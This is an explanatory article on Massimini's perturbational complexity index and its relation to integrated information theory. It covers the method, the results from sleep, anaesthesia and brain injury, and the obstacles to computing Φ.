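# Marcello Massimini and integrated information theory: what the perturbational complexity index tests

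## What Massimini took from integrated information theory

Marcello Massimini is a neurophysiologist at the University of Milan who studies how people lose and regain consciousness in sleep, under anaesthesia and after coma. He trained as a doctor, took a PhD in neurophysiology and worked at Laval University in Canada, the University of Wisconsin and the University of Liège, according to the author note for Massimini and Tononi's *Sizing up Consciousness*. He and his colleagues devised the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how hard it is to compress the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. PCI is high when people are awake and low when they are in deep sleep or under general anaesthesia, and clinicians have used it to assess brain-injured patients.

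The index came out of integrated information theory (IIT), which the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi put forward in 2004. IIT is the theory that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of cause-effect structure in a physical system. Massimini has worked with Tononi for about two decades. How much his experiments depend on IIT is a separate question from how much they support it, because an experimenter can build a good instrument from one idea in a theory without making the rest of the theory any less doubtful.

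### Photodiodes, a camera and a cortex

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, imagined a person and a photodiode, a simple light detector, facing a screen that switches on and off. Both can tell light from dark. But the photodiode has only two states, so when it registers light it rules out one alternative, which is 1 bit of information. A person who sees light rules out darkness and also every frame of every film the screen might have shown. The example illustrates differentiation, the degree to which a system can be in many distinct states or respond in many distinct ways.

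Differentiation alone is not enough for consciousness. An idealised one-megapixel camera sensor has a million photodiodes and 2^1,000,000 possible states, but nobody thinks it sees anything. Tononi's explanation was that the photodiodes do not affect one another. The camera would work just as well if its chip were cut into a million pieces, whereas cutting up a cortex in the same way would end consciousness. The camera lacks integration, the degree to which the parts of a system act as one whole that cannot be split without loss.

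Massimini retells both thought experiments in an Italian essay, *Complessità e coscienza*, and applies them to a puzzle about the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the skull that helps to coordinate movement. It has more neurons than the cortex, yet a surgeon can remove it and the patient remains conscious. In IIT's terms, the cerebellum resembles the camera because it consists of many specialised modules with no long-range connections between them. A network has the opposite problem if every element connects equally to every other, because a push anywhere turns the whole network on and then off again, so it has few distinct states. The thalamocortical system (the cortex and the thalamus beneath it) avoids both problems because its areas specialise in features such as colour, shape and sound, and long fibres connect them.

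Tononi turned the comparison into a quantity, Φ (phi). To calculate it, you divide a system into parts A and B, replace A's outputs with random noise that covers everything A could send, and measure how varied B's responses are. You then do the same from B to A and add the two figures. Repeating this for every way of dividing the system in two identifies the division across which the parts affect each other least, allowing for their size. Φ is the total for that division, and it is zero for the camera.

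The figure can be low either because A's outputs hardly affect B or because they all have the same effect. Massimini looked for both in sleeping people.

### The six axioms and the current definition of Φ

Tononi's group has since revised the theory several times. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from experience rather than from the brain, and list six axioms, properties they take to be true of every conceivable experience. Their example is a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

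- Existence: there is an experience.
- Intrinsicality: it exists for the person who has it.
- Information: it is specific. The wall is a wall, and white.
- Integration: it is one whole. The left side of the room does not come as a separate experience from the right.
- Exclusion: it is definite. It takes in this scene, not half of it, and not the wall behind the person's head as well.
- Composition: it has structure. Wall, bed and body are distinct, and the body is on the bed.

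Each axiom has a corresponding postulate about the physical substrate, the set of units that would account for the experience. In IIT, to exist physically is to have cause-effect power, which means that other things can make a difference to the units and the units can make a difference in turn. The substrate must have this power over itself, in a specific way, as one whole, with definite borders and an internal structure. The postulates can't be deduced from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an "inference to a good explanation", so a reader can accept all six axioms and still reject the postulates. Some axioms are also less secure than others. In *Integrated information theory*, a fairly sympathetic assessment from outside Tononi's group, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) accept exclusion as a reasonable assumption but note that introspection does not make it obvious.

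The route to Φ now runs as follows.

1. Take a set of units in its current state and hold everything outside the set fixed.
2. Find the past state and the next state that the current state singles out most strongly. For the next state, the measure is p(next | now) × log₂[p(next | now) / p(next)], where p(next) is the average over every state in which one could have started the system.
3. Cut the set into parts in every allowed way, and find the cut that weakens these causes and effects least. The loss across that cut, taking the smaller of the loss on the cause side and the loss on the effect side, is the set's integrated information, written with a small φ.
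4. Compare the set with all the sets that overlap it. Only the one with the highest φ counts as a substrate of consciousness.
5. Inside the winning set, work out which causes and effects each subset specifies, and how these overlap. Add up the φ values of all these components. The total is Φ, the quantity of consciousness, and the structure itself is its quality.

Two on-off units, which have four joint states, can illustrate step 2. If the current state always leads to one next state that would otherwise occur a quarter of the time, the measure is 1 × log₂4 = 2. If it leads there only half the time, the measure is 0.5 × log₂2 = 0.5. For step 4, Albantakis and colleagues give a toy system of three units in which one pair has a φ of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and one member of the pair alone has 0.06. The pair has the highest φ, so it is the conscious system, and the third unit is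 outside it even though they interact.

The theory then claims that an experience is identical to the structure that step 5 yields. It also requires the integration to be physical and "not merely functional", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* puts it.

Massimini's experiments rely on only a small part of integrated information theory: integration, differentiation and the idea that both are matters of cause and effect. Tononi had proposed all three by 2004. The experiments don't identify the set of neurons with the most integrated information or map a structure inside it.

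### Why stimulate the brain

The first two ideas are older than IIT. According to Barrett and colleagues, Tononi and Gerald Edelman argued in the late 1990s that every experience is both integrated and differentiated, and that brain dynamics should show the same combination. Tononi added a claim about what is sufficient for consciousness in his 2004 paper. A year later, Massimini, Tononi and colleagues published an experiment on sleeping volunteers. They used TMS-EEG, which stimulates the cortex with a brief magnetic pulse (TMS) and records the brain's electrical response at the scalp (EEG).

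Sleep was a good test case because the obvious explanations for the loss of consciousness had failed, as Tononi and Massimini described in *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?* (2008). In deep NREM (non-rapid-eye-movement) sleep, cortical neurons fire at average rates close to those of quiet wakefulness, and sensory signals still reach the cortex. A drop in fast synchronous activity, known as the gamma rhythm, seemed a more promising explanation because one study had found the rhythm low in NREM sleep. But some studies found it just as low in REM sleep, when people dream vividly, and it can be high under anaesthesia.

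One can record all of these without perturbing the brain, and if IIT is right, they are the wrong kind of thing to measure. Φ concerns what the parts of a system can do to one another across all the states they could be put in, whereas a recording of spontaneous activity shows only what the parts happened to do. Activity in two regions may rise and fall together because one drives the other, or because a third region drives both. In *Complessità e coscienza*, Massimini points out that all the clocks in the world, however well synchronised, do not make up a single system. To test whether clocks are connected, one would have to push a hand on one and see whether the others moved.

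Massimini, Tononi and three colleagues made this into a general method in *A perturbational approach for evaluating the brain's capacity for consciousness* (2009). They wrote that "it may not be sufficient to observe the brain in action", and that the experimenter should disturb different parts of the cortex to see whether the regions interact causally (integration) and produce specific responses (information, which corresponds to differentiation). They proposed the method for patients who neither respond to commands nor show purposeful behaviour.

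Some of the design choices are practical. The pulse has to reach the cortex directly because a sound or a flash might get no further than the structures below it. The subjects have to be human because only people can report on waking that they had experienced nothing. The prediction for deep sleep comes from the two ways in which Φ can be low, which could occur together. If the thalamocortical system breaks up into independent modules, the response stays local, and if its repertoire shrinks, the response is much the same whichever area the experimenter stimulates.

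Still, stimulating the cortex with a magnetic coil falls far short of measuring Φ. Tononi's definition takes into account every output that one part of the system could send to the other, while a coil delivers one sort of push to one patch of cortex at a time. Tononi and Massimini called an exhaustive measurement in the human brain "a daunting proposition" and aimed to test the theory "at least at a gross level". The case for perturbation also does not depend on the identity claim. Anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on causal interaction between cortical areas has the same reason to stimulate the cortex and observe the response, whatever they think consciousness is.

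### A chart with no agreed units

Massimini gives a second argument for a new measure, with little mention of IIT. In *The Distribution of Consciousness*, Massimini (2016) asks the reader to draw a chart. The horizontal axis lists people, apes, dolphins, birds, octopuses, bees, plants, stones, telephones and computers. The vertical axis shows primary consciousness, the capacity for the simplest experiences, such as the pain of a burnt fingertip. Descartes would have drawn a peak at humans and zero everywhere else, while Montaigne would have drawn a nearly flat line across the animals. Massimini thinks opinion is as divided now as it was then, because people still argue from analogy or personal feeling.

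Behaviour is the first candidate for an objective guide to consciousness, but it is unreliable. Alex, an African grey parrot, learned about 150 words and could count to six, and bees tell each other the distance and direction of food by dancing. A chess computer also does impressive things, yet most people would say it has no consciousness because it follows rules that humans gave it. Massimini argues that much complex animal behaviour may likewise follow genetic rules. People can also be conscious while lying still, as when they dream or are paralysed but hear everything. He cites an estimate that doctors wrongly class about 40% of minimally conscious patients as vegetative (awake but unconscious).

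Brain size is no better a guide to consciousness. A sperm whale's brain weighs seven kilograms and a human's 1.4. Correcting for body size puts humans first with a score of 6.5, dolphins next with 5.5 and the sperm whale at 0.26. But the correction works only for mammals and ignores the number of neurons. Counting neurons is also a poor guide, because the cerebellum has about 80 billion of the human brain's 100 billion neurons and seems to contribute almost nothing to experience.

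Massimini wants a measure, which he calls M, that has a principled basis and is calibrated in people. Researchers would first check that M is high in wakefulness and low in deep sleep, seizures and anaesthesia. They would then try it on people who seem unconscious but later report an experience, as after a dream or ketamine anaesthesia, and next on brain-injured patients who can still communicate a little. If M passes these tests, they would apply it to patients who cannot communicate at all "and just trust it". They would apply it to parrots and octopuses last.

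This procedure is sensible, but it still depends on behaviour, because every step of the calibration relies on what people say, at the time or afterwards. Massimini is open about that. Theory also has a fairly small role. M could be the activity of some group of neurons or an index of synchrony, and the same checks would sort good candidates from bad. IIT helps to choose which M to try first. It would matter more at the octopus stage, where there are no reports to check against and researchers would need some reason to think that the property that matters in a human cortex also matters in a nervous system with two thirds of its neurons in the arms.

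### How far he goes with the theory

Massimini certainly took the idea for the measurement from IIT. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone developing PCI without first having some version of the theory. Massimini's views on the rest of the theory differ across his writings.

In *The Distribution of Consciousness*, which he wrote alone, Massimini proposes to start from "self-evident axioms", as IIT does, but he uses only two of them, integration and differentiation. His central postulate is that consciousness "requires an optimal balance" of the two in thalamocortical networks. This is weaker than a claim about what consciousness is, which the essay doesn't make. The essay also doesn't mention Φ, and Tononi's theory appears only in the title of a work in the notes. Massimini calls the measurements "a first attempt" that the next experiments may overturn.

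*Complessità e coscienza* is more favourable to IIT. In it, Massimini names the theory, credits it to Tononi and explains Φ. He calls TMS-EEG an "empirical approximation" of the theoretical quantity, which is a strong term for a method that he also says can give only a rough estimate. But he keeps attributing the theory's claims to the theory, and he makes his predictions conditional, with phrases such as "if the theory is correct".

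Massimini's joint work with Tononi leans further towards IIT than his own essays do, though to varying degrees. The two wrote a popular book in Italian, *Nulla di più grande* (2013), and then *Sizing up Consciousness* (2018) for Oxford University Press. The publisher's abstract of the second book describes IIT as "a guiding principle" and the book as "a preliminary attempt" to find a general rule, which is close to the tone of Massimini's essays. The exception is a 2016 overview of IIT in Nature Reviews Neuroscience, written with Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch, which states outright that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure.

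Barrett and colleagues distinguish strong IIT, which identifies consciousness with the theory's own quantities in every system, from weak IIT, which says only that integration and differentiation help to explain consciousness in brains. In 2016, Massimini co-signed a statement of strong IIT with Tononi and also published his own essay, which needs only weak IIT. The two pieces may differ partly because the first was written to explain the theory and the second to argue for a measure. Either way, the co-signed article is not a premise of the experiments.

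## How the perturbational complexity index works and what it found

### The first test, in sleeping volunteers

Massimini, Tononi and four colleagues described their first test in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005). Six people lay with their eyes closed and fell asleep while a coil delivered a magnetic pulse to the right premotor cortex roughly every two seconds. This area helps plan movement and has long-range connections to many other areas. Sixty electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response.

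When the subjects were awake, activity began under the coil within about 15 milliseconds, then moved back and forth among premotor and prefrontal areas on both sides of the brain for about 300 milliseconds. In NREM sleep, the first wave was twice as large, but in all six people it stayed where it began and died out by 150 milliseconds. In stage 1, the light sleep at the start of the night, the response spread only to the matching area in the other hemisphere.

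The distance a response travels is a poor index of consciousness, because a stronger pulse during NREM sleep can set off a slow wave that covers much of the cortex, with many regions switching on together and staying on for a few hundred milliseconds. Judged by distance alone, that sleeper would appear to be awake. Massimini's group needed a number that would be low for both the local response and the widespread, uniform one. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), with Massimini as senior author, proposed PCI for this purpose in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*.

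### From a magnetic pulse to a number

The calculation has six steps.

1. **Stimulate and record.** A navigation system uses a scan of the person's brain to aim the coil at one spot, which receives a couple of hundred pulses. A 60-channel EEG records the response, and the researchers average it over the pulses. PCI uses the first 300 milliseconds.
2. **Estimate the sources.** Each electrode picks up a mixture of currents from all over the cortex. Many arrangements of current could produce the same scalp voltages, so the researchers combine a model of the head with a rule that favours solutions with little total current.
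3. **Test against baseline.** A bootstrap test, which resamples the data many times, shows how large a current would have to be to stand out from the activity before the pulse.
4. **Build a binary matrix.** Each row is a source and each column a moment in time. An entry is 1 if the current at that source passed the test at that moment, and 0 otherwise.
5. **Compress.** An algorithm computes the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the matrix, which is a count of the distinct patterns needed to rebuild a string of zeros and ones.
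6. **Normalise.** The researchers divide the count by the count they would expect from a random string of the same length with the same share of ones.

The last two steps give the formula:

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

Here c is the pattern count, L is the number of entries in the matrix, and H is its source entropy. If p is the fraction of entries that are 1, then H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is 1 when ones and zeros are equally common, about 0.47 when a tenth of the entries are ones, and 0 when all entries are the same. For long random strings, c approaches L × H / log₂(L), so PCI approaches 1.

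Three strings of 16 digits illustrate the pattern count. The algorithm moves from left to right and lengthens each pattern until it no longer matches anything earlier in the string. The earlier match may overlap the pattern, so a long repetition counts only once.

| String | How it splits | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
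| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 |

The normalisation makes sense only for much longer strings. If the alternating string ran to a million digits, it would still have three patterns, and its score would be 3 × 19.9 / 1,000,000, or about 0.00006. A million coin tosses would need roughly 50,000 patterns and score about 1. The constant string has no score at any length, because the formula divides by H, which is zero. A brain in which no source passes the statistical test has no score for the same reason, so Casali and colleagues warn that PCI is reliable only when the pulse triggers a significant response.

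Integration affects PCI through how widely the response spreads. If activity stays near the coil, most rows of the matrix contain only zeros and compress to almost nothing. Dividing by H partly corrects for the scarcity of ones, but they are still concentrated in a few rows, so the matrix has far fewer patterns than it would if they were scattered at random. Differentiation affects PCI through how much the rows differ. If the whole cortex switches on and off together, the matrix contains plenty of ones, but each row is nearly a copy of the one before, so it still compresses well. PCI is high only when the activity reaches many areas and they respond at different times.

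The formula gives its highest scores to randomness, so noise in the matrix would seriously inflate the index. The first and third steps keep most of it out. Background activity and muscle twitches aren't synchronized with the pulse, so averaging over 150 pulses shrinks them by a factor of about 12 (the square root of 150) without shrinking the brain's consistent response. The statistical test then sets most of the remaining noise to zero. This filtering is the main technical advantage over computing the complexity of an ordinary EEG recording, in which unrelated activity in disconnected areas also looks complex.

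### Sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 208 recordings from 52 people, 32 healthy and 20 with brain injuries. Some of the data came from earlier experiments, including the 2005 sleep study.

| State | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
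| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Propofol, lighter sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

Among healthy people, the lowest PCI while awake was 0.44 and the highest after loss of consciousness was 0.31. This gap is impressive because it held between single recordings, not just between group averages, which many brain measures can distinguish. In people who were awake, neither the site nor the strength of the pulse made a significant difference to PCI. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.51 awake, and 0.21 and 0.23 in two recordings from NREM sleep. Both sleep values were low even though a weak pulse produced a local response and a strong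 one a widespread wave. This is what the designers wanted, since a simple measure of how far the response spread would have been misled by the widespread wave.

For about the first 100 milliseconds after the pulse, complexity grew at similar rates whether or not people were conscious. It then levelled off in the unconscious recordings but kept growing in the waking ones.

The patients' results are harder to interpret. Clinicians had examined each patient four times in a week with a standard scale of behavioural signs, and PCI scores matched their diagnoses. People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can communicate only with their eyes, scored as high as healthy people. Minimally conscious patients, who show limited but deliberate behaviour such as following an object with their eyes, scored lower but still above 0.31. This agreement is a necessary check, but it can't by itself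 show that PCI detects the conscious patients whom behavioural diagnosis misses, which is the reason for wanting the index. Casali and colleagues called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for tests on larger, independent samples.

### Dreams and ketamine

Most of the healthy people in these experiments were either awake and responsive or unresponsive because they were asleep or sedated. An index of responsiveness would have separated them as well as an index of consciousness. Massimini's calibration procedure therefore includes dreamers and people given ketamine, who do not respond but can later report having had an experience.

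Casali and colleagues' evidence on dreaming is limited because they could record responses through all the stages of sleep in only one volunteer. This person's PCI was 0.39 while falling asleep and 0.46 in REM sleep, which is within the waking range. On waking from REM, the volunteer reported a dream.

Ketamine provided a better test because people given anaesthetic doses become as unresponsive as they do under other anaesthetics but often describe vivid dreams afterwards. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to the three drugs, six to each. They stimulated each volunteer's brain before giving the drug and again once the volunteer became unresponsive.

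| Drug | Mean PCI awake | Mean PCI on the drug (range) | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | No experience recalled |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | No experience recalled |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | Long, vivid dreams in all six |

Propofol and xenon lowered PCI in different ways. Under propofol the response was weak and stayed near the coil, while under xenon it was a large slow wave that spread across the cortex in much the same form everywhere. Under ketamine the response resembled the waking one, even though the volunteers' ordinary EEG showed some of the large slow waves that usually accompany unconsciousness.

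This is the most informative of the early experiments because PCI tracked what people said they had experienced rather than how they behaved. Sarasso and colleagues contrast PCI with an older marker, the P3b, a late brain response to sounds. Earlier studies had found that both propofol and ketamine suppress the P3b, so it would not have distinguished the people who had dreamed.

The experiment relies on the volunteers' memory. A volunteer who had an experience under propofol and forgot it would count as unconscious, and one who made up a dream on waking from ketamine would count as conscious. Sarasso and colleagues think both are unlikely. They questioned the volunteers within minutes and found the ketamine dreams long, structured and unchanged an hour later. They also point out that the volunteers were healthy and had no memory deficits, but this is less reassuring for propofol, because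 sedatives can impair memory. One person given xenon had an impression of having felt something just before waking but couldn't say what. In a more recent experiment, *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* (2025), researchers repeatedly woke people from propofol sedation and asked about dreams, which left less time to forget.

### The 0.31 cutoff

Clinicians need a cutoff to use PCI on patients who cannot communicate. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set one using 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could all report whether they had been conscious. The recordings covered wakefulness, unconsciousness and states such as dreaming, in which people are conscious but cut off from their surroundings. A single cutoff separated the conscious recordings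 from the unconscious ones without error. According to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* (2021), the cutoff in general use is 0.31, and researchers usually take lower values to indicate unconsciousness.

The perfect score arose partly because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cutoff to fit those same 150 people. Their results from patients are a more independent test. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above the cutoff, a sensitivity of 94.7%. Nine of the 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state also scored above it.

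Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, tested the same cutoff on a new sample. Most of the team worked at a neurology centre in Moscow, but two were Massimini's colleagues in Milan. Of the 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above the cutoff, as did 4 of the 11 who were awake but unresponsive. The two studies had similar results for minimally conscious patients but differed more for unresponsive ones (21% above the cutoff in the first study, 36% in the second). With only 11 unresponsive patients in the second study, that difference may be due to chance.

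Casarotto and colleagues write that the high-scoring vegetative patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness" that their behaviour doesn't show, which is a more careful claim than saying that doctors had missed conscious people. Nobody can check whether these patients are conscious. A score of 0.5 in a healthy sleeper who reported nothing on waking would have counted against the index, but the same score in a vegetative patient counts as a possible discovery. Researchers therefore can't work out a false-positive rate for the patients who most need the test, and confidence in a high score rests on the assumption that the cutoff works as well in a badly damaged brain as it does in people who can report their experience.

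A low score is also inconclusive. Two of the 38 minimally conscious patients fell below the cutoff despite showing signs of awareness. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case, a 47-year-old woman who had had a brain haemorrhage. Her behaviour met the criteria for a minimally conscious state, but her PCI was 0.28. After 20 daily treatment sessions of repeated magnetic stimulation, she could follow simple commands and her PCI was 0.37. With one patient and no comparison group, the case is weak evidence about the treatment, but it shows that the index and the bedside examination can give conflicting results for the same person in the same period. Bai and colleagues suggest that her condition may have been fluctuating.

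A low score can also have a more mechanical cause, since a pulse aimed at damaged tissue may produce little or no response even if the rest of the cortex works well. Clinicians can use brain scans to avoid visible damage and can stimulate several sites. Casali and colleagues aimed for four sites in each patient, but gaps in the skull and surgical drains sometimes put a site out of reach.

### Clinical use and later variants

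PCI has been slow to reach ordinary hospitals because it is hard to compute. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review by an international expert group, notes that PCI requires at least 60 EEG channels, source modelling and complex statistics, which may limit its routine use outside academic centres.

In 2019 Massimini and his colleagues introduced a faster version, PCI-ST (for "state transitions"). It reduces the EEG response to a few main components and measures how much more often these move between distinct levels after the pulse than before it, without estimating cortical sources or using the Lempel-Ziv count. The method needs fewer electrodes and much less computing, and it works on recordings from inside the skull. According to the 2026 review, its sensitivity was 91.9%, slightly below the original's, and it still identified vegetative patients with complex responses.

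The review also covers newer work on prognosis, in which PCI-ST helped to predict which patients would recover consciousness. The best results came from the 9–12 Hz frequency band. Patients who responded to repeated magnetic stimulation also had higher values before the stimulation began. A prediction of recovery may be more useful to a doctor than an assessment of whether the patient is conscious now, and it is easier to test because some patients do recover and can then be examined in the usual way. But the choice of frequency band needs to be checked on new patients, because a setting that works best in one sample often does less well in the next.

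Casali and colleagues declared no competing interests in 2013, but the 2026 review's disclosures list Massimini as a cofounder and shareholder of Intrinsic Powers. The company has developed a TMS-EEG device called Presence for detecting consciousness in unresponsive patients after severe brain injury, according to *Intrinsic Powers, Inc*, a promotional page from the startup programme Creative Destruction Lab. This commercial interest makes replication by groups with no stake in the company more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the earlier results.

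Other researchers have asked whether the pulse is necessary. An ordinary EEG is cheap, and most hospitals have one. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (2015) reported this decrease without using stimulation. Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019), in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, measured how steeply the resting EEG's power falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. Under propofol, xenon and ketamine, this slope correlated highly with PCI, and under ketamine it stayed close to its waking value overall. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) offers an explanation. In a computer model of the whole brain, the conditions that produced complex responses to a pulse also produced complex spontaneous activity. Measures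 of spontaneous activity could also assess consciousness in real recordings from wakefulness and anaesthesia.

These findings weaken the practical case for the coil, at least in anaesthetised people with healthy brains, but the case is stronger after brain injury. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues studied minimally conscious patients. Some had a resting EEG that consisted mostly of slow delta waves, with very little of the alpha rhythm typical of relaxed wakefulness, and might have seemed unconscious from those rhythms alone. Every patient in the study had a PCI in the conscious range, consistent with their brief but clear signs of awareness.

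## How the index differs from phi

Researchers have calculated PCI for several hundred people, but according to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has calculated Φ for a brain or any other real physical system. Both quantities concern how the parts of a system affect one another when disturbed, but calculating Φ requires far more information.

Calculating Φ starts with a transition probability matrix, a table of the chances that a system will move from each possible state to every other. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) describe building this table by systematically manipulating the system and observing what follows, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. A system of ten on-off units has 1,024 possible states, so its table has about a million entries. A PCI measurement, by contrast, uses the same kind of pulse a couple of hundred times, always aimed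 at one spot.

| | PCI | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Average EEG response to a pulse | Probability of every transition between states |
| Scale | Large cortical areas, over 300 milliseconds | Whichever units and time steps maximise integrated information |
| Partitions | None | Every allowed way of cutting the system |
| Boundaries | The experimenter assumes them | The calculation finds them |
| Time | Many moments, averaged | One moment |
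| Axioms covered | At most two of six | All six |

In IIT, the scale that matters for consciousness is the one with the most integrated information. Finding it means comparing different ways of dividing matter into units, different time steps and different definitions of a state (whether a neuron fires, say, or how many spikes a group of neurons produces). EEG offers little choice of scale, because each electrode picks up the combined currents of many neurons. A 2021 review from Massimini's group, by Sarasso and colleagues, lists the spatial and temporal grain of complexity, and its location in the brain, among the problems still to solve.

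Because PCI doesn't use partitions, it can register integration where Φ would be zero. A chain of units that passes signals in only one direction could produce a widespread, varied response, but its Φ is zero because it can be cut without any loss in IIT's sense. This difference hardly matters in the cortex, which is full of connections running both ways, but it would matter in a system without them.

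Φ is also calculated for a single state, whereas PCI averages the brain's responses to pulses that arrive while it is in many different states. In *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, Virmani and Nagaraj (2016) used the version of IIT current at the time to calculate Φ for a network of three logic gates, and found that it ranged from 0.25 to 1.92 depending on which gates were on. PCI is therefore closer to a measure of what a brain is capable of than of how conscious it is at one instant, which fits Massimini's frequent references to the "capacity" for consciousness. Virmani and Nagaraj call PCI's link to theories of integrated information "rather weak", partly because its designers never derived the index from such a theory.

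### Why nobody has computed Φ for a brain

Phi is hard to compute partly because there are so many ways to cut a system in two. Each of n units can go in group A or group B, which gives 2^n assignments. Swapping the labels changes nothing, so there are half as many distinct splits, and one of those leaves a group empty. The number of possible cuts is therefore 2^(n−1) − 1.

| Units | Two-way splits |
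|---|---|
| 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 511 |
| 20 | 524,287 |
| 60 | about 5.8 × 10^17 |
| 100 | about 6.3 × 10^29 |

A computer that checked a billion two-part splits a second would need 18 years for 60 units and about 20 trillion years for 100. The full calculation would take even longer, because the current version of IIT also allows cuts into three or more parts. Ten units can be divided into groups in about 116,000 ways. One also has to repeat the search for every subset of the units and for every way of grouping small units into larger ones.

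Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) report in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* that the computation needed to find phi in IIT 3.0, the previous version of the theory, grows roughly as n × 53^n, where n is the number of units. Each extra unit therefore multiplies the work by more than 50. They put the practical limit at 10 to 12 units, unless one makes special assumptions about the system.

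Barrett and colleagues raise a different problem, which faster computers wouldn't solve. The formula for Φ needs the probability of each next state given the present state alone. Some descriptions of a system don't supply this because the next state also depends on the past, which makes the system non-Markovian. Suppose someone records a neuron as firing or silent in each millisecond. A neuron can't fire again immediately after firing, so say that a silent neuron has no chance of firing next if it fired a millisecond ago, and a 10% chance otherwise. The chance that a silent neuron fires next could then be anything from 0 to 10%, depending on how often it fired in the preceding millisecond. IIT treats all present states as equally likely, but this leaves the past unspecified, so the calculation has no definite input.

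Counting the recent past as part of the neuron's state could repair this example. But IIT requires a comparison across all scales, and Barrett and colleagues argue that even one scale with memory leaves the result undefined. Two of them had earlier considered treating all past histories as equally likely, and found that the answer doesn't always converge as the history gets longer. A defender of IIT might exclude scales with memory from the comparison, but that would be a new rule and would need some basis in the axioms.

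Continuous quantities are also a problem. A neuron's voltage, for example, has no hard upper or lower bound, so its possible values can't all be made equally likely.

Marshall and colleagues, who include Tononi, treat the obstacle mainly as one of measurement and computing. They propose searching only the most promising states and cuts, and measuring the resulting errors in networks small enough to solve exactly. This could work for artificial systems, whose transition probabilities follow from their design, but researchers would first have to measure those probabilities in a brain. The proposal also assumes discrete units whose transitions a table fully describes, so it doesn't answer the objection about memory.

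### Proxy or approximation

Supporters of IIT have often said that PCI approximates something in the theory. Tononi, Melanie Boly, Matteo Grasso and colleagues described PCI as designed to approximate two of IIT's postulates in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, a 2022 commentary in Behavioral and Brain Sciences. In *Complessità e coscienza*, Massimini called TMS-EEG an "empirical approximation", which is at least as strong a description.

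Barrett and colleagues cite the commentary as an example of misusing the word "approximate". They write that one quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and the difference between them has a known limit. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because physicists can calculate the largest possible error. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because the two tend to go together but no formula relates them. By this standard, PCI is also a proxy for Φ.

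They are right that PCI doesn't approximate Φ. The commentary's narrower claim about two postulates isn't much easier to defend, because a postulate is a requirement on a system and it's unclear what an error bound would apply to. Whether PCI is an approximation or a proxy affects how much the experiments prove. If PCI approximated Φ, its drop in dreamless sleep would be close to direct evidence that Φ drops when consciousness fades. If PCI is a proxy, the drop could reflect some other property that usually accompanies PCI.

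Tononi's side has partly accepted this reasoning. Marshall and colleagues discuss three simplified versions of Φ that researchers can apply to data, and conclude that "they cannot be reliably used to test the theory itself" because nobody has systematically checked them against Φ. PCI isn't one of the three, but the same argument applies to it.

Nilsen and colleagues compared Φ with several simpler measures in 2,032 random networks of three to six on-off units, with connections that either excited or inhibited. They put each network into every possible state and recorded what followed. For the comparison, they used each network's highest Φ across its states, calculated with IIT 3.0. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the networks exactly as Φ did.

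| Measure | All networks | Without networks whose peak Φ was 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Φ*, a simplified version of Φ | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.72 | 0.62 |

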